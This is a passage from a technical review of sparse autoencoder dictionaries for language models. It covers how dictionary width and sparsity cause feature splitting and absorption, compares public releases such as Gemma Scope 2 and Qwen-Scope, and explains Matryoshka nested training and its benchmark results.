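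Peng and colleagues also compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, including some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum 15%. Similarity between the collections alone does not easily explain the dictionaries' overlap, since it should have raised the match rate for both methods.

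The test closest to a catalogue user's needs used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. For each label, the researchers picked the single latent and firing threshold that best identified it, then scored that choice on held-out examples. The largest dictionaries, with widths of 65,536 or 131,072, had the highest average scores at every level of all three hierarchies, for broad labels as well as narrow ones. The places test worked only after the researchers put each city's name into a question such as "what continent is [city] in", because without the question no dictionary had a latent that reliably detected the continent.

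### Why splitting disappeared when more latents could fire

Some parent latents got worse before they improved. The table follows the Gemini latent that best identifies words starting with "a" and gives, for each two-letter beginning, the share of held-out words on which it fires.

| Width | Active latents allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
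| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, which included part of the general "a" direction. The "a" latent had become a detector for "ah" words and a minority of the others. At a width of 131,072, the general latent reappeared alongside the specific ones.

Peng and colleagues explain this using molecules, their name for latents that combine several atoms. A small dictionary learns one molecule for a whole family, a medium one learns a molecule for each child that combines it with the parent, and a large one learns the parent and children separately. The punctuation example in the first section went through the same early stages, but adding a fourth slot didn't bring back the parent.

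Two differences explain this. The punctuation example penalized latents for firing, whereas a TopK dictionary only limits the number of active latents. The example also gave every feature the same strength. Suppose instead that the strengths of punctuation and the comma vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the mean squared error on commas for merged latents (with directions $p + c$, $p + s$ and $p + q$) and for separate ones ($p$, $c$, $s$ and $q$).

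| Active latents allowed | Three merged latents | Four separate latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0 |

If only one latent can fire, the merged comma latent is the better choice because it captures some of both features. If two can fire, the separate latents reconstruct every comma exactly, which the merged ones can't do. In a real dictionary, the limited number of active latents must also represent topic, language and everything else in the text, so a tight limit favours merged latents throughout the dictionary.

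The researchers saw this effect when they retrained the smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents. The dip in the parent's score disappeared, and they conclude that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. This result weakens one piece of evidence for the theory. The "a" latent returned in a dictionary that was 64 times as wide, but that dictionary also allowed four times as many active latents. When the limit was fixed at 128, the parent was never lost, so there was no return that greater width could explain.

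The higher limit on active latents prevented splitting, but at a width of 4,096 it also reduced the share of persistent latents from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron.

### Sparsity as a second setting of grain

Sparsity can change the grain of a dictionary in the opposite direction too. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study families in which several children are present at once, such as a text that mentions apples, bananas and pears. In their model, each child adds the shared family direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If $n$ children are present, the dictionary can describe them in two ways:

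- With one latent per child, the reconstruction is exact and the penalty is $\lambda n$. Each of these latents includes the family direction, like the merged comma latent.
- With a single "fruit" latent, the penalty is only $\lambda$, but the dictionary loses the children's own parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 n$.

The costs are equal when

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 n}{n-1}$$

When the penalty is above this value, the "fruit" latent gives a lower loss than the child latents, and below it the child latents do better. If each child's own part is half as long as the shared part ($\alpha = 0.5$), the boundary is 0.50 for two children and about 0.31 for five. At a penalty of 0.4, it is therefore better to use a separate latent for each fruit in a text with two fruits, but only the "fruit" latent in a text with five. With one child there is no boundary, because the child latent always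 gives the lower loss. The comma is an example of this case, and there the merged latents had the lower loss.

Strong pressure towards sparsity can therefore remove either the parent feature or its children. If the children occur one at a time, it favours narrow latents with the parent merged into them. If they occur together, it favours the parent and drops the children. A publisher can't rely on adjusting sparsity to make the whole catalogue coarser or finer.

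Zhang and colleagues call the second outcome absorption because the parent absorbs its children. Chanin and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense. Zhang and colleagues note the difference and say their boundary doesn't predict absorption in Chanin's sense. Readers should check which meaning a paper uses before comparing its results with another's.

The evidence for the boundary is strongest in artificial data. The boundary predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings tested, although this check compared the two descriptions directly, without any training. Trained TopK autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

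The test on a real model used public dictionaries for Pythia-160M and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It measured how much better the dictionary's directions matched each family's parent than its children. The theory predicts a larger gap for families with a lower boundary, and the correlation between gap and boundary was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On families not used to develop the measure, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly regrouping the children did not reproduce these correlations.

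These results deserve some caution because the researchers developed this measure after their preregistered one failed. The preregistered measure, based on which latent fired most strongly, gave a correlation of +0.41, but they had predicted −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to differences in family size. The test also compares families within a dictionary, using family size as a proxy for the number of children present. It does not compare dictionaries with different sparsity, so it is only indirect evidence that changing the sparsity would change the grain.

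In one intervention, adding a family's parent direction to the activations at layer 6 raised the model's preference for the parent category by a median of 0.0523. Adding a child direction raised it by the same amount, while random directions had almost no effect. Both directions evidently carry something the model uses, but the experiment can't show that the parent has a separate effect.

### Choosing the number of active latents

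If too few active latents cause splitting, a publisher might allow more. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) finds that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have too low an L0 (the average number of latents active per input), which makes them mix correlated features. But too high an L0 also produces mixed latents, because the autoencoder then has other ways to reach a low error. The paper proposes an indirect measure for finding the right L0. The measure found the right value in artificial data, and in language models its result matched the L0 at which small sets of latents were best at detecting known concepts.

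Raising the limit on active latents can also make a dictionary's entries depend more on the random initialization. In TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents for GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the limit from 32 to 80 increased the variance explained from 86% to 90%, but reduced the share of latents that reappeared in nearly every run from 62% to 50%. Lim and colleagues saw a much steeper fall on Pythia-70M, from 64% of latents at a limit of 64 to 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. A limit of 256 was extreme for a model with 512-dimensional activations, and most latents at that setting hardly ever fired. Still, a publisher who raises the limit to keep broad concepts intact may get a less reproducible list.

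### What a publisher could take from this

The results reasonably support using one wide dictionary with enough active latents, at least as a first choice. If the theory holds, common broad concepts keep their entries as width grows, and users can look for coarse and fine concepts in the same dictionary. Peng and colleagues argue that this reduces the need to build a hierarchy into the dictionary during training. Users would still need a way to tell which entries are broad, though the researchers could extract parent-child pairs from the largest Gemini dictionary after training.

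The persistence figures come from comparing directions, which can miss absorption, as in the punctuation example, so they are less reassuring than they look. The "a" latent in the 2,048-wide dictionary has a similarity of roughly 0.9 to the one in the largest dictionary, above the threshold of 0.7, yet it misses three quarters of the words starting with "ab". Peng and colleagues also matched latents by when they fire, and by that measure 60% of Gemini latents and 66% of Nemotron latents persisted at a width of 4,096.

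More than a third of the entries therefore lack a counterpart in at least one larger dictionary. Some may combine several concepts that a larger dictionary would separate, and others may result from the random initialization. A user can't tell which by looking at a single entry. The frequency results suggest that the problem is worse for rare concepts, so the persistence of common entries would be least useful to an auditor searching for an unusual behaviour.

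Making a dictionary very wide may not be enough to separate coarse features from fine ones. In the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues think these latents are molecules with a shared San Francisco component and suspect that the sparsity penalty was too high, but they have not tested this explanation on Claude. In their own Gemini dictionaries, the median similarity between the latents for words starting with "a" fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768 to 0.01 at 131,072. The number of active latents also doubled over that range, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from width.

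The evidence comes from embedding models, which limits the argument more than any of these details. An embedding summarises a whole text, while most published catalogues describe the activation at a single token. That activation is usually taken from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and updates. A summary of a text may retain broad topics more easily than a vector the model uses to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. Until someone runs it, publishers of language-model catalogues can't assume that 70% of their entries would still appear at a different width.

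## Publishing one layer at several dictionary sizes

An entry in one dictionary may have no match in a dictionary of another size, so a publisher can release several sizes for the same layer and let users choose. A user who finds a small dictionary too coarse can then switch to a larger one. Several of the largest public releases offer multiple sizes for at least some models.

### Separate dictionaries for the same activations

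The publisher trains a separate autoencoder for each width on activations from the same place in the model. For widths $m_1, m_2, \dots$, the combined loss is a plain sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}^{(m_1)} + \mathcal{L}^{(m_2)} + \dots$$

Each term depends on only one dictionary's encoder and decoder. No term rewards a latent in the large dictionary for matching or subdividing one in the small dictionary, so each dictionary turns out the same as if the publisher had trained it alone.

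The numbering of the latents is arbitrary too. Swapping latents 5 and 900 in an ordinary dictionary, along with their encoder and decoder weights, doesn't change the loss. Latent 315 in one dictionary therefore has no special relation to latent 315 in another.

Dictionaries published for the same layer rarely differ only in width. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's first large release, for the Gemma 2 models. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The training jobs ran at different speeds, so they did not all process the same activations in the same order. For one set of dictionaries, meant for studying feature splitting, the researchers used the same sparsity weight $\lambda$ at every width from 16,000 to 524,000. L0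 can still differ across this set because it also depends on width.

The successor, for the Gemma 3 models, gives more direct control over L0. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, choose a target $L^*$ for the number of active latents and use the loss

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(\|f(x)\|_0 - L^*\right)^2$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. The penalty grows as this number moves away from the target in either direction, so dictionaries of different widths can have about the same L0. For one combination of width and L0 in each of their larger sweeps, the researchers also released copies trained from other random starts. Users can compare these copies to see how much two lists differ when the width stays the same.

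### What the main releases contain

The table compares four releases. Widths are rounded, so 16k means 16,384 latents and 262k means 262,144 (written as 256k in the Gemma Scope 2 paper). Qwen-Scope covers models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and its details come from the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B, and its widths come from a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

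| Release and models | Widths at every layer | Further widths at selected layers | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 16k, 65k | 32k, 131k, 262k and 524k at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 | several values per width |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 16k, 131k | 32k, 65k, 262k and 524k at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 | several values per width |
| Gemma Scope 2, five sizes of Gemma 3 | 16k, 262k | 65k and 1M at four depths | targets of 10 and 100 at every layer; 10, 50 and 150 at the four depths |
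| Qwen-Scope, five dense models | one width per model: 32k, 64k or 80k | none | 50 and 100 |
| Qwen-Scope, two mixture-of-experts models | 32k, 128k | none | 50 at 32k; 100 at 128k |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 32k, 128k | none | set by a TopK rule |

Gemma Scope 2 has residual-stream dictionaries in four widths, with three L0 targets per width, at the layers 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. The twelve dictionaries at each of these layers describe the same activations and have about 4.2 million latents in total. Other layers have two widths and two L0 targets.

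Qwen-Scope offers much less choice of width. For dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network, the Qwen team set the width to 16 times the length of the activation vector. This gives larger models larger dictionaries, but anyone comparing the dictionaries of a small and a large Qwen model is then changing both the model and the width. Users of a dense model also have no second width to try.

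The Qwen team added a wider dictionary for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The added dictionary is four times as wide, to capture more fine-grained features, but it also allows 100 active latents instead of 50. Peng and colleagues found that raising this limit can by itself restore broad latents, so a user who finds different entries in the two Qwen dictionaries can't tell whether the width or the limit caused the difference.

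Even specialists find it hard to keep track of which dictionary sizes are available. For example, the comparison by He and colleagues omits the 128k dictionaries in Qwen-Scope and the 1M dictionaries in both Gemma releases.

### What a sweep costs

Gemma Scope used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 dictionaries, counting each sparsity setting separately. The second release was larger, with about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*.

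Once a publisher has stored a layer's activations, it can reuse them to train dictionaries of additional widths. Activations for 8 billion tokens at one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes. Training compute still rises steeply with width, because the compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of latents and the widest dictionaries were also trained on more tokens. By this estimate, a 1M dictionary in Gemma Scope took about 256 times as much compute to train as a 16k one, because it had 64 times as many latents and was trained on four times as many tokens. In a series with one dictionary at each of the seven widths, the 1M dictionary would account for about two thirds of the training compute.

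Labelling costs also grow with the number of latents. At the rates EleutherAI reported for GPT-2, labelling the twelve residual-stream dictionaries at one depth of one Gemma 3 model would cost about $3,600 with Llama 3.1, or $24,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three quarters of either amount would be spent on the 1M dictionaries, and a cheaper labelling model would not change that share. Gemma Scope 2 covers ten models, a base version and a chat version at each of five sizes. Labelling these dictionaries at four depths in every model would cost about $145,000 with Llama 3.1, or $950,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

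A publisher on a limited budget can therefore add small and medium widths quite cheaply. Extending the range upwards is what costs money.

### What publishers recommend

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream dictionaries with 262k latents and a medium L0 (30 to 60) for finding latents connected to a behaviour or steering a model. According to the announcement, these should suit most people, though the 16k and 65k widths may also be useful. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the page accompanying the downloads for one of the chat models, recommends a width of either 64k or 256k, also with a medium L0, and suggests browsing Neuronpedia for a qualitative sense of what each width contains.

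The advice differs for circuit analysis, which traces how latents in earlier layers affect those in later ones. It often uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. Google DeepMind expects wider transcoders to give a richer analysis, but suggests that users may prefer 16k latents over 262k because the wider ones can require far more computation, especially for large models.

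The second recommendation is based on saving compute, which is sensible for someone with limited hardware, but it gives no reason to think that a 16k dictionary describes a circuit's steps at the best level of detail. A narrow dictionary may lack specific latents needed to describe some circuits, such as Nabeshima's Lily latent, and the researcher's hardware would then determine which explanation they could find.

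The recommendation to use a 262k dictionary with a medium L0 for behavioural work is harder to assess, because Google DeepMind presents it as a judgement about what will suit most people and cites no comparison in which 262k did better than 65k or 1M. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries and higher L0 targets gave better reconstructions without much effect on how interpretable the latents were. Based on that result alone, the best choice would be the widest dictionary with the highest L0. The recommendation probably draws on the team's experience of using the dictionaries, which is a reasonable basis for a default but is hard for an outsider to check.

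A publisher's choice of which combinations to train can also limit users, as much as its advice does. The recommended medium L0 target exists only at the four selected depths, so an auditor who finds a relevant latent there and wants to follow the concept into neighbouring layers has to change L0 as well.

### How entry quality changes with width

Several measures improve with dictionary width, including reconstruction in both Gemma Scope and the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues. But Lieberum and colleagues warned that some of the additional latents in a wide dictionary may represent combinations of features, and said it was unclear whether this would help or harm practical uses.

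Interpretability scores show little sign of a problem with wide dictionaries, but the scoring method may be unable to detect one. In the test that McDougall and colleagues used, a language model writes a label for a latent from text samples on which it fires and samples on which it doesn't. A model then uses the label to sort further samples into the same two groups. Rarely active latents tended to score slightly better, which may favour wide dictionaries because their latents generally fire less often, as the first Gemma Scope release showed. The samples on which a latent doesn't fire are also unlikely to include many of the cases it should have covered, unless someone deliberately looks for them.

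Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look for such cases. Their measure, sensitivity, is the share of new, similar texts on which a latent fires. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it and gave them to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new passages with the same shared property. They left out the latent's label. In early trials, including it had made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general. The test therefore compares a latent with its own examples and does not directly measure whether the catalogue's label is right.

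The researchers applied the test to 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65k, and between 0.85 and 0.87 at 1M. Latents in the widest dictionaries therefore failed to fire on 13 to 15% of the new passages, about twice the rate at 65k. At a given width, sensitivity was higher in dictionaries with a higher L0. Both patterns remained after the researchers accounted for how often latents fire. Average sensitivity also fell with width in a set of smaller dictionaries that covered seven designs and two models.

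A latent could fail this test because the new passages were poor imitations. The researchers mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with genuine examples and unrelated text, then asked people to judge them without telling them which was which. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore seem to be cases where the latent missed text it should have activated on.

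Some latents with good interpretability scores still had low sensitivity. In a 1M dictionary, 1,347 of the tested latents had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. These are a small minority, but an auditor who relied on interpretability scores would miss them.

The averages also leave out much of each dictionary. The researchers excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the example was shortened. This removed 51% of latents from the 65k dictionary and 79% from the 1M dictionary. The excluded latents include the rare, specific ones that a user might look for in a wide dictionary, and their sensitivity is unknown.

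The test can also miss absorption. For example, the latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short", so none of its examples contains "short" as an activating word. The test reveals this exception only if GPT-4.1-mini happens to use that word. A latent can therefore score well while missing an entire group of cases. Sensitivity detects scattered misses better than systematic ones.

Even reconstruction doesn't always improve with a larger dictionary. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16k and 65k latents on Qwen3-1.7B at the same L0 targets, then replaced the real activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. For the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the wider dictionaries gave less stable results across layers, and their reconstruction at one early layer was relatively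 poor. The researchers suggest feature splitting and absorption as possible causes but did not test for either. The wider dictionaries may also have been undertrained, since both widths were trained on 5 billion tokens, whereas Gemma Scope used twice as many tokens for its 65k dictionaries as for its 16k ones.

Wider dictionaries tend to reconstruct activations better, but their individual entries may be less reliable. This gives users some reason to look up a concept in dictionaries of more than one width.

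### Looking up one concept at two widths

A user who wants to know how GPT-2 Small represents physical size can choose from several dictionaries for layer 8. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, released them with different numbers of latents, and Neuronpedia lists each one as a separate source. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, Neuronpedia labels latent 315 "nouns related to the concept of something being wide or extensive".

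In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, the user might find these two entries:

- Entry 18995, which Neuronpedia labels "technical specifications and measurements".
- Entry 5403, which Neuronpedia labels "artwork details such as dimensions, materials used, and pricing".

Either might be a narrower version of entry 315, or both might be unrelated to it. The labels are too vague to tell. The addresses don't help, because each combines a dictionary's name with a position in that dictionary. Entry pages list latents with similar directions, but on these pages the lists include only latents from the same dictionary.

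Training also leaves no record of which narrow entries replaced a broad one. The latents in the larger dictionary never belonged to the smaller one, so "splitting" does not mean that one latent literally divided. Someone has to compare the two finished dictionaries to establish how their latents are related.

Anthropic's identifiers for Claude 3 Sonnet latents have the same limitation. Templeton and colleagues list a latent for sycophantic praise as 1M/847723 and one for sarcastic praise as 34M/19415708, where the first part gives the dictionary size. These identifiers provide no evidence that the larger dictionary split a general praise latent by tone.

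Labels can also differ because a catalogue used different models or procedures to write them. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the labels for all three GPT-2 entries above. For an entry in a 262k Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, Neuronpedia shows a label that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote using a different procedure. Labelling methods can also differ within one release. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* (2025) lists new labels for many Gemma Scope dictionaries, including both the 16k and 65k dictionaries at five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and both the 16k and 131k dictionaries at five layers of Gemma 2 9B. The list omits layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the layers with the full range of widths. A difference between a new label and an older one may therefore reflect a change in labelling method as well as a change in the latent.

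According to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page, users can search labels across the whole site or within one release, one model or chosen dictionaries. A search for "punctuation" can therefore return entries from several widths at once. This helps users find candidates, but the results are a list of similar descriptions, in which a broad latent and its possible children appear as independent entries.

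Testing the latents on the same text is more informative, and users can do this themselves. Lin tested a latent for words starting with Z, in a nested dictionary, this way. He sent 427 such words from an English Scrabble list to Neuronpedia's activation-testing service, and the latent fired on every one. Running the same list on latents from two widths would show which words the broad latent does not fire on and which narrow latents fire on them instead. A complete list of words starting with Z is easy to compile, but nobody has a comparable list for deception or bias, so an auditor could check only the cases they had thought of.

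For circuits, a Neuronpedia tool comes closer to a direct comparison. Users studying Gemma 2 2B can generate a graph of the latents involved in a prompt, then switch to a different set of transcoders for the same prompt. The options are Gemma Scope's transcoders and a set that spans several layers, so differences between the graphs can't be attributed to width alone.

Goodfire's products offer one dictionary. For Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire released access to the model with interpreted latents from an intermediate layer and an interactive map for browsing them. Neuronpedia also hosts this dictionary as a single source. Offering one dictionary makes the product simpler because customers who want to steer the model don't have to compare widths. But if the available latent is broader or narrower than the behaviour they want to change, they can't try another width.

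### Nested training in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 combines several published widths with nested, or Matryoshka, training, in which the first latents of a dictionary must also work as a smaller dictionary. Google DeepMind adopted a version of this method partly because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption. When Gemma Scope 2 launched, Google DeepMind (2025) said the technique resolves certain flaws in the original Gemma Scope. But the technical paper lists whether nested dictionaries help with splitting as an open problem.

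Nested training gives the numbering some meaning. McDougall and colleagues report that low-numbered latents fire considerably more often than later ones, though the order is not strict. A low number is therefore a rough sign that an entry is common. It is weaker evidence that the entry is broad, because a common latent can still represent something specific, such as a comma.

In principle, a user could make coarser versions of the 262k dictionary by keeping only its first $m$ latents, for a value of $m$ at which training required those latents to reconstruct the activation. But the technical paper, the announcement and the download page don't give these values. The paper's training section lists other settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and its loss formulas omit the nested term.

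Someone who wants a coarser list than the 262k dictionary can open the separate 16k dictionary, or keep only the first 16,384 latents of the larger one and hope that this cutoff is close to a boundary used in training. The two lists would be the same length but come from separate training runs, and the technical paper does not report how closely they match.

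## Nested dictionaries: how Matryoshka training works and what it improves

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, places smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so entries don't have to be matched across separate dictionaries. The first 2,048 latents might form a small dictionary, the first 6,144 a larger one that contains it, and so on up to the full list. A latent has the same index and decoder direction at every width that includes it. The method is also meant to stop narrow latents from taking over cases that belong to broad ones.

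### One training step

Bussmann and colleagues train a single encoder and decoder, as for an ordinary dictionary, but measure the reconstruction error several times. For a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths, the loss on one activation is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - \Big(b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The inner sum stops at latent $m$, so each term of the outer sum is the error when using only the first $m$ latents. The last term is a standard addition that helps latents that have stopped firing become useful again. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full width, this is the loss of an ordinary dictionary.

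The formula has no sparsity penalty because sparsity is controlled by BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times K$ largest firing strengths in a batch of $B$ activations and sets the rest to zero. Tokens have $K$ active latents on average, but the number can vary between tokens. After training, a fixed threshold replaces BatchTopK, so whether a latent fires no longer depends on the other latents or the rest of the batch.

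The main experiments used dictionaries of 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. With $K = 40$, one training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes firing strengths for a batch of 2,048 activations. BatchTopK keeps the 81,920 largest across the whole dictionary.
2. The decoder starts from its bias and adds the contributions of the first 2,048 latents. The squared difference from the real activation is the first error.
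3. The decoder adds the next 4,096 latents to the running total, which gives the second error. It does the same with the next 8,192, the next 16,384 and the last 34,816.
4. The optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the five errors.

| Latents | Size of group | Errors that include the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 |
| 2,049 to 6,144 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 6,145 to 14,336 | 8,192 | 3 |
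| 14,337 to 30,720 | 16,384 | 2 |
| 30,721 to 65,536 | 34,816 | 1 |

All five reconstructions use the latents in the first group. One of them uses only that group, so training favours first-group latents that reduce the error on many different tokens. Only the full reconstruction uses the last group, so its latents can specialise in whatever the first 30,720 latents leave unexplained.

### Why dropping the parent stops paying

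The punctuation example shows the effect of the extra errors. Suppose the first prefix contains one latent and the full dictionary contains four. The table compares three ways to choose the four latents. With all four available, each choice reconstructs every punctuation mark exactly.

| First latent | Later latents | Error with the first latent alone | Error with all latents | Active latents per token |
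|---|---|---|---|---|
| all punctuation | what distinguishes each mark | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| punctuation except commas | comma, with punctuation merged in; what distinguishes the other two marks | 1.00 | 0 | 1.67 |
| comma, with punctuation merged in | full stop and question mark, each with punctuation merged in | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary loss depends only on the last two columns, which favour the dictionary without a parent. Nested training adds the error of the first latent alone, which favours the general latent. A latent for "punctuation except commas" leaves commas completely unexplained in the first prefix, which doesn't include the comma latent. The general latent here is not a pure punctuation direction, because its direction is $p + (c + s + q)/3$, as in the narrowest dictionary of the first section.

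Nested training still leaves some pressure to use fewer active latents. An intact parent fires as a second active latent on every comma, and under BatchTopK it takes a place that another feature could have used. Nested training counters this pressure by adding a penalty when the parent stops firing on commas. The penalty is larger when the parent is common and when several prefixes contain the parent without its children.

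This works only if a prefix boundary separates the parent latent from the child. If both are in the same group, every error term that includes one includes the other, and absorption lowers the loss as much as it would in an ordinary dictionary. More than half of the latents in the Gemma dictionaries are in the last group, with no boundary between them.

### Tests with known parents and children

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. A child could be present only when its parent was, and each feature added its own direction to the activation. They trained an ordinary and a nested autoencoder with 20 latents each. In the ordinary autoencoder, a parent's latent stopped activating when one of its children was present, and parent and child latents had similar directions. The nested autoencoder's parent latents activated whether or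 not a child was present, and its latents closely matched the true directions, with small traces of other features.

This was a favourable setting. Both autoencoders had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the researchers tuned the nested one's sparsity to the true average of 1.23 features per example. Nobody knows either number for a language model. They also drew new prefix lengths at random for every batch, so during training a boundary could fall between almost any parent and child. For Gemma they used fixed prefixes, which scored slightly better on their benchmarks but put no boundaries inside the large groups.

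The second test used the first section's small model, which was trained on children's stories. In that model, the latent for female words stopped firing on Lily when the ordinary dictionary grew from 300 to 1,000 latents. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents with the same average sparsity had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its broad latent still fired on the female names. A user can therefore find both the particular name and the general concept, without a hidden exception for Lily in the general entry.

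The researchers chose this example by hand, using a viewer that links latents across dictionary sizes. The example shows that a nested dictionary can keep a parent intact, but not how often it does.

### Absorption and splitting in Gemma-2-2B

For a broader comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained five nested dictionaries on 500 million tokens, with L0 values from 20 to 320, and compared them with six other designs trained on the same data in the same order. Most of the measures come from *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark suite. Two of the Matryoshka paper's authors also worked on that suite. Adam Karvonen co-led it, and Neel Nanda helped supervise it. The absorption test is more independent because David Chanin, who did not co-write the Matryoshka paper, helped implement it.

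The absorption test checks whether first-letter latents have exceptions, like the S latent that didn't fire on "short". A classifier first predicts each word's first letter directly from the model's activations. The test then finds the dictionary's main latents for each letter and looks for words that the classifier gets right but on which those latents don't fire. If another latent aligned with the letter's direction fires instead, the word counts as absorbed. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary.

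This is a very large difference. Someone relying on a first-letter entry in the ordinary dictionary would often run into hidden exceptions. The basic rate counts a latent as either firing or silent. According to *Feature Hedging*, the suite also scores partial absorption, in which the parent still fires but more weakly.

*Tree SAE* (2026), from another group, compares several designs at different sparsity levels and in different layers. It similarly finds much less absorption and splitting in nested dictionaries than in ordinary TopK ones. The group was proposing a rival design, so it had no obvious reason to favor the Matryoshka method.

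To measure splitting, the benchmark trains a classifier for each first letter on the single most useful latent, then on two, then on three. If an additional latent clearly improves the classifier, the concept counts as split. At an L0 of 40, the nested dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK dictionary needed three.

A lower number is not always better. Chanin points out that a model might represent "the letter L" as "capital L or lowercase l", in which case two latents would describe the model more faithfully than one. Still, the result shows that a user looking for the general letter is more likely to find it in a single entry.

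### Shared parts

Nested training should also reduce the number of latents that contain the same part. In the punctuation example, the merged latents for comma and full stop both include $p$, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. When the parent has its own latent, the other latents don't have to include it.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this by finding, for each latent, the highest similarity between its decoder direction and any other in the same dictionary. The average was considerably lower in the nested dictionaries. They also trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of a separate nested dictionary of 36,864 latents and an ordinary one of the same width. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the dictionary it described and used an average of four per direction. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary dictionary's directions and 42% in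 the nested dictionary's.

The 55% is not comparable to the identical figure that Leask and colleagues reported for GPT-2, because the model and the relative size of the meta-SAE were different. The gap between 55% and 42% is more informative, since both numbers come from the same procedure. Shared structure also increased with width in the ordinary dictionaries but stayed roughly constant in the nested ones. Even so, a short list of parts captures 42% of the variance in the nested dictionary's directions.

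### Probing, labels and concept removal

Sparse probing measures whether single latents match concepts that people care about. The researchers used 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, computer code and news. For each task, they picked the most relevant latent and trained a classifier on it alone. The nested dictionaries did better than ordinary BatchTopK ones at every L0 tested.

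These tasks are closer to what users search for than first letters are, but the score is noisy. When Chanin ran the single-latent version five times on one unchanged dictionary, the results varied so much that two dictionaries would have to differ by about 0.035 in accuracy for a single run of each to tell them apart. But on artificial data with known features, dictionaries that matched the true features better tended to score higher. A consistent advantage across several values of L0 therefore deserves some weight, while a small advantage at one value deserves very little.

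The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label and score 1,000 latents, much as was done for Gemma Scope 2. The nested latents scored about as well as the BatchTopK ones and better than those of many other designs. Nested training doesn't seem to make entries harder to label, although this kind of score can miss absorption.

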